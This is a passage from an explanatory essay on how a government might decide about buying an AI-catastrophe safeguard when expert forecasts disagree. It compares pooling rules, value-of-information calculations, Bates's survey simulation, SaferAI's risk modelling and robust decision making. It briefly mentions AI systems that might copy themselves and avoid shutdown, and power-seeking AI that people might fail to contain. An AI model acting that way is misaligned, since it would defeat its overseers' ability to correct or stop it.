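The match occurs because, in a choice like this between two options, the two regrets are equal when the midpoint of the range equals the break-even risk, and the midpoint of 0.12% and 20% is their average. A government could also compromise by giving some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. It would then buy if the worst case got more than about 25% of the weight, the same figure as in the linear pool. A government that refuses to choose a number therefore still has to make the judgment that the number would have expressed.

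These rules also ignore every forecast between the lowest and highest. If another 100 forecasters said 1%, the linear pool would fall to 1.2% and a government using it wouldn't buy the safeguard, but the range and decisions based on it would stay the same. But if a single respondent said 100%, a government that plans for the worst case would pay up to 10 units for the safeguard. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed first discarding probabilities that are too unreliable, then planning for the worst of those that remain. This can exclude a careless respondent's answer, but someone has to decide which forecasts are reliable enough to keep.

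The choice between permissive rules can matter when there are more than two options. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a forum post, describes maximality, a rule under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. An option is permissible if the person prefers no other option to it. When the only options are to buy the safeguard or not, maximality and E-admissibility both permit the government to do either.

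Maximality and E-admissibility disagree if the government can also buy a cheaper safeguard that costs 0.3 units and removes 4% of the risk. This safeguard is never the best choice, because doing nothing is better when the risk is below 7.5% and the full safeguard is better when it is above 3.3%. E-admissibility therefore rules it out, but maximality permits it because no single alternative is better across the whole range. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues examine this weakness of comparing options two at a time. E-admissibility seems the better rule here, since the government could do better than the cheaper safeguard whatever the risk is.

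### When disagreement makes it worth learning more

For a single choice, the spread of the forecasts doesn't matter once the government has settled on an overall probability. The net benefit is a linear function of the risk, so averaging the net benefits at 20% and 0.12% gives (1.5 − 0.488) ÷ 2, or 0.506 units, the same as if both forecasters had said 10.06%. This is still true if the government is cautious about large losses. It might count a catastrophe as more than 100 units, which would lower the break-even risk, but its expected utility would still depend only on the overall probability.

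The spread does matter if the government can learn more before committing. Suppose it gives each forecaster a 50% chance of being right, and research could show which one is. If the answer is 20%, the government buys the safeguard and gains 1.5 units. If the answer is 0.12%, it doesn't buy and gains nothing. With the research, it gains 0.75 units on average, compared with 0.506 from buying straight away, so the research is worth up to 0.244 units, almost half the price of the safeguard. If both forecasters had said 10.06%, there would be no disagreement for research to resolve.

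| Chance that the concerned forecaster is right | Overall risk | Decision without research | Value of a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.0% | Buy | 0.05 |
| 50% | 10.1% | Buy | 0.24 |
| 25% | 5.1% | Buy | 0.37 |
| 10% | 2.1% | Don't buy | 0.15 |

A definite answer is most valuable when the overall risk is close to the break-even point, where the government is most likely to be making the wrong choice.

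Whether to wait for the answer depends on how easily the government can reverse its decision. If it can cancel the safeguard and get its money back, it should buy now and do the research afterwards. If it can't, it has to compare the value of the answer with the protection it loses by waiting. If the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, waiting is better only if less than about 24% of the total risk falls in the waiting period. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to release a model's weights, since it can't take them back after others have copied them.

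Research rarely gives a definite answer, and even an informative result may not change a particular decision. The strongest crux in the adversarial collaboration was whether evaluators will find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Suppose the government starts by trusting Blake (the sceptic) and Yael (the concerned participant) equally. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's view gets more weight because she thought the finding more likely, and the linear pool of their revised forecasts is about 21%. If evaluators don't find them, the pool is about 9%. The government buys the safeguard either way, so resolving the crux has no value for this purchase. If the safeguard cost twice as much, it would break even at 10%, and the government would not buy it if evaluators failed to find the abilities.

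### Disagreement as uncertainty about a model's inputs

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) uses the spread of forecasts to estimate how likely it is that we live in a low-risk world. Bates, a health economist, started from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which AI causes an existential catastrophe only if six conditions all hold. They include strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, difficulty in aligning them, and a failure to stop those that seek power. Bates asked readers of three online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each condition, assuming that the earlier ones held, and 42 people answered. Multiplying the typical answers together gives a risk of 18.7%.

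Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no alien civilisations. The simulation picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. In more than half of the runs, the risk was below 3%. Low answers have a large effect because high ones can't make up for them. If one step has a probability of 10%, the total can't exceed 10% even if every other step is certain.

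The simulated risks had a mean of 9.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate. A government would buy the safeguard if it used the 9.6% figure but not if it used 1.6%.

Readers objected to that choice of average, and for this purpose they were right. If the simulated worlds are real possibilities and we don't know which one we live in, the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their risks. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to pool 42 people's opinions, but the result isn't a probability averaged over possible worlds.

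Another objection was that the simulation mixes different people's answers. One reader imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and one who gives each step 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks each step's answer from either forecaster at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every simulated world contains several of the 10% answers. When asked about this, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together.

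| | Answers mixed at random | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers therefore cut the mean nearly in half. Bates considered correlated answers the most serious limitation of the analysis, but didn't think the correlations in the survey were strong enough to overturn its main conclusion.

The 1.6% also depended heavily on a few low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the figure rose to about 7%, enough to justify the safeguard. The result also depends on the six-step model, which lists what must go wrong, as sceptics tend to do. A model that listed what must go right would probably have produced many high-risk worlds by the same method.

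Bates's main advice was to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and especially whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. This value-of-information argument doesn't depend on the 1.6%, but it does assume that the simulated worlds differ in ways research could discover. A survey answer of 50% could mean that the respondent thinks alignment is either easy or nearly impossible, in which case research could reveal which is true. The same answer could also mean that she thinks the outcome depends on chance events decades away, which nobody can investigate now.

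Bates wrote the essay for a contest announced by the Future Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it a third prize of $25,000 in a separate contest with 135 entries. But Schukraft (2023) notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

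The research organisation SaferAI uses a method that avoids mixing different experts' assumptions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method behind the ransomware study with nine experts, who estimated factors such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each stage. The analysts turn each expert's ranges into probability distributions and run a simulation:

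1. Pick one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Calculate the damage those values imply.
4. Repeat many times and report all the results together, as a mixture.

Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attacks a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects ten attacks with a 1% chance. The first therefore predicts 100 successful attacks a year and the second predicts 0.1, for an average of about 50. An analyst who averaged each factor first would multiply 505 attacks by 5.5% and get about 28, using a combination of assumptions that neither expert holds.

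SaferAI's method is still a linear pool, but it pools the experts' results after the calculation. This partly answers Morgan's objection to averaging experts' estimates before putting them into a nonlinear model. It also preserves information that a single average would lose. If two experts' results form separate clusters, a reader can see both and calculate the chance that damage will exceed a given limit.

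The results can also guide research. Murray and colleagues suggest checking which factor's uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, and which disagreement between experts most affects the result. They expect quantities, such as the number of attackers, to need attention first, and the ransomware experts did disagree most about those.

The method has been easier to apply to cyberattacks than it would be to a loss of control over AI, because cyberattacks have known stages and some past data. Even so, one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the method probably underestimates the risk when rare attacks cause most of the damage. They also model representative scenarios in detail and don't produce a total for all AI risk, so a government deciding on a safeguard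 against catastrophe in general would have to estimate that total some other way.

### Testing plans instead of combining forecasts

Robust decision making starts with the government's plans and looks for the futures in which they fail. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) propose that analysts ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Lempert and Popper describe a robust plan as one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens, which is close to keeping the largest regret small. They trace the approach to work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and the transition of eastern European countries to market economies.

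Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used the method in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* to test mixes of munitions against a wide range of plausible futures, and found one strategy that was robust across many of them.

An analyst would vary the safeguard's effectiveness as well as the risk. If the safeguard removes a fifth of the risk, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 2.5%. If it removes only 2% of the risk, it breaks even at 25%, and even the concerned forecaster should reject it. A government that studied only the probability of catastrophe might miss that the decision depends just as much on whether the safeguard works.

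Neither buying the safeguard nor doing nothing is robust across the range from 0.12% to 20%, so the next step is to look for a better plan. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies with built-in ways to adapt, such as a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. The government might spend 0.05 units on preparations now and buy the full safeguard only if evidence supports the concerned forecaster. Suppose this evidence is reliable and arrives after a tenth of the risk has passed.

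| Plan | Net benefit if the risk is 0.12% | Net benefit if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | −0.488 | +1.5 | 0.488 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Prepare, then decide | −0.05 | +1.25 | 0.25 |

The staged plan has the smallest regret and, if the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, the highest average net benefit. Someone who pools the forecasts and someone who treats the spread as deep uncertainty could therefore both choose it. But if the evidence never arrives, or arrives only with the catastrophe, the government has spent 0.05 units and has no protection. In the high-risk case, its regret is then 1.55 units, more than if it had done nothing. A staged plan for AI therefore depends on good warning signs, and the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration agreed on few.

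Robust decision making also doesn't always remove the need for probabilities. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast it with planning for a best-estimate future. It is a good way to find better options and hidden assumptions, but if every remaining plan fails in some futures, the government still has to judge how seriously to take those futures. For the original safeguard, that means judging whether the risk is above or below 5%, which is a narrower question than how likely an AI catastrophe is.

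### What to publish with the forecasts

People who publish expert forecasts seldom know which decisions readers will use them for, and a single pooled number suits only some of those decisions. The three pairs of medians below show how much the choice of pool can matter. In each pair, a group's median counts as one forecast.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Decision at a break-even risk of 5% |
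|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe: 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% | Depends on the pool |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe: 12% and 2.13% | 7.1% | 5.2% | Buy |
| 2022 tournament, extinction: 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% | Don't buy |

Readers who see both pooled forecasts can tell whether the choice of pooling rule matters. They also need to know the exact outcome and time frame being forecast, because a safeguard's benefit depends on what the catastrophe would destroy. A safeguard that would save all of humanity justifies more spending than one that would save a tenth of it.

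Each person's answer is the most useful thing to publish, without names if necessary. Readers can then apply another pooling rule, count how many estimates fall on each side of a break-even risk, or check how much the result depends on a few extreme responses. The file should include answers of 0% and 100% as the forecasters gave them, along with any values the analyst substituted. If the forecasts come from a model with several steps, the file should keep each person's answers together, because readers can't otherwise check for the problem in Bates's simulation.

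Results should also be reported separately for each group, along with the group's size and how the organisers chose its members. Inviting 18 sceptics and four concerned participants to the adversarial collaboration, instead of 11 of each, would have lowered the linear pool to 3.7% and reversed the purchase decision. A reader who sees only the pooled figure can't tell that the decision depended on who was invited.

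The analyst should name the pooling rule, explain why it suits the forecasters, and show the results under at least one other rule. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If each assigns all their remaining confidence to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule combines their forecasts into a probability of 4.2%. Each expert alone would favour the safeguard, but the combined figure is too low to justify it. That figure could be right if the experts had independent evidence of safety, but badly wrong if they had read the same papers, so readers need to know which the analyst assumed.

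Decision-makers also need the reasoning behind the forecasts. Jackson and colleagues observe that studies of catastrophic AI risk usually leave uncertainty and disagreement implicit, in narrative discussion or a set of scenarios. They call for tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different levels of detail. A public report might include every forecast and a summary of the reasoning, while a regulator would also see the full risk model, including details of possible attacks that would be unsafe to publish.
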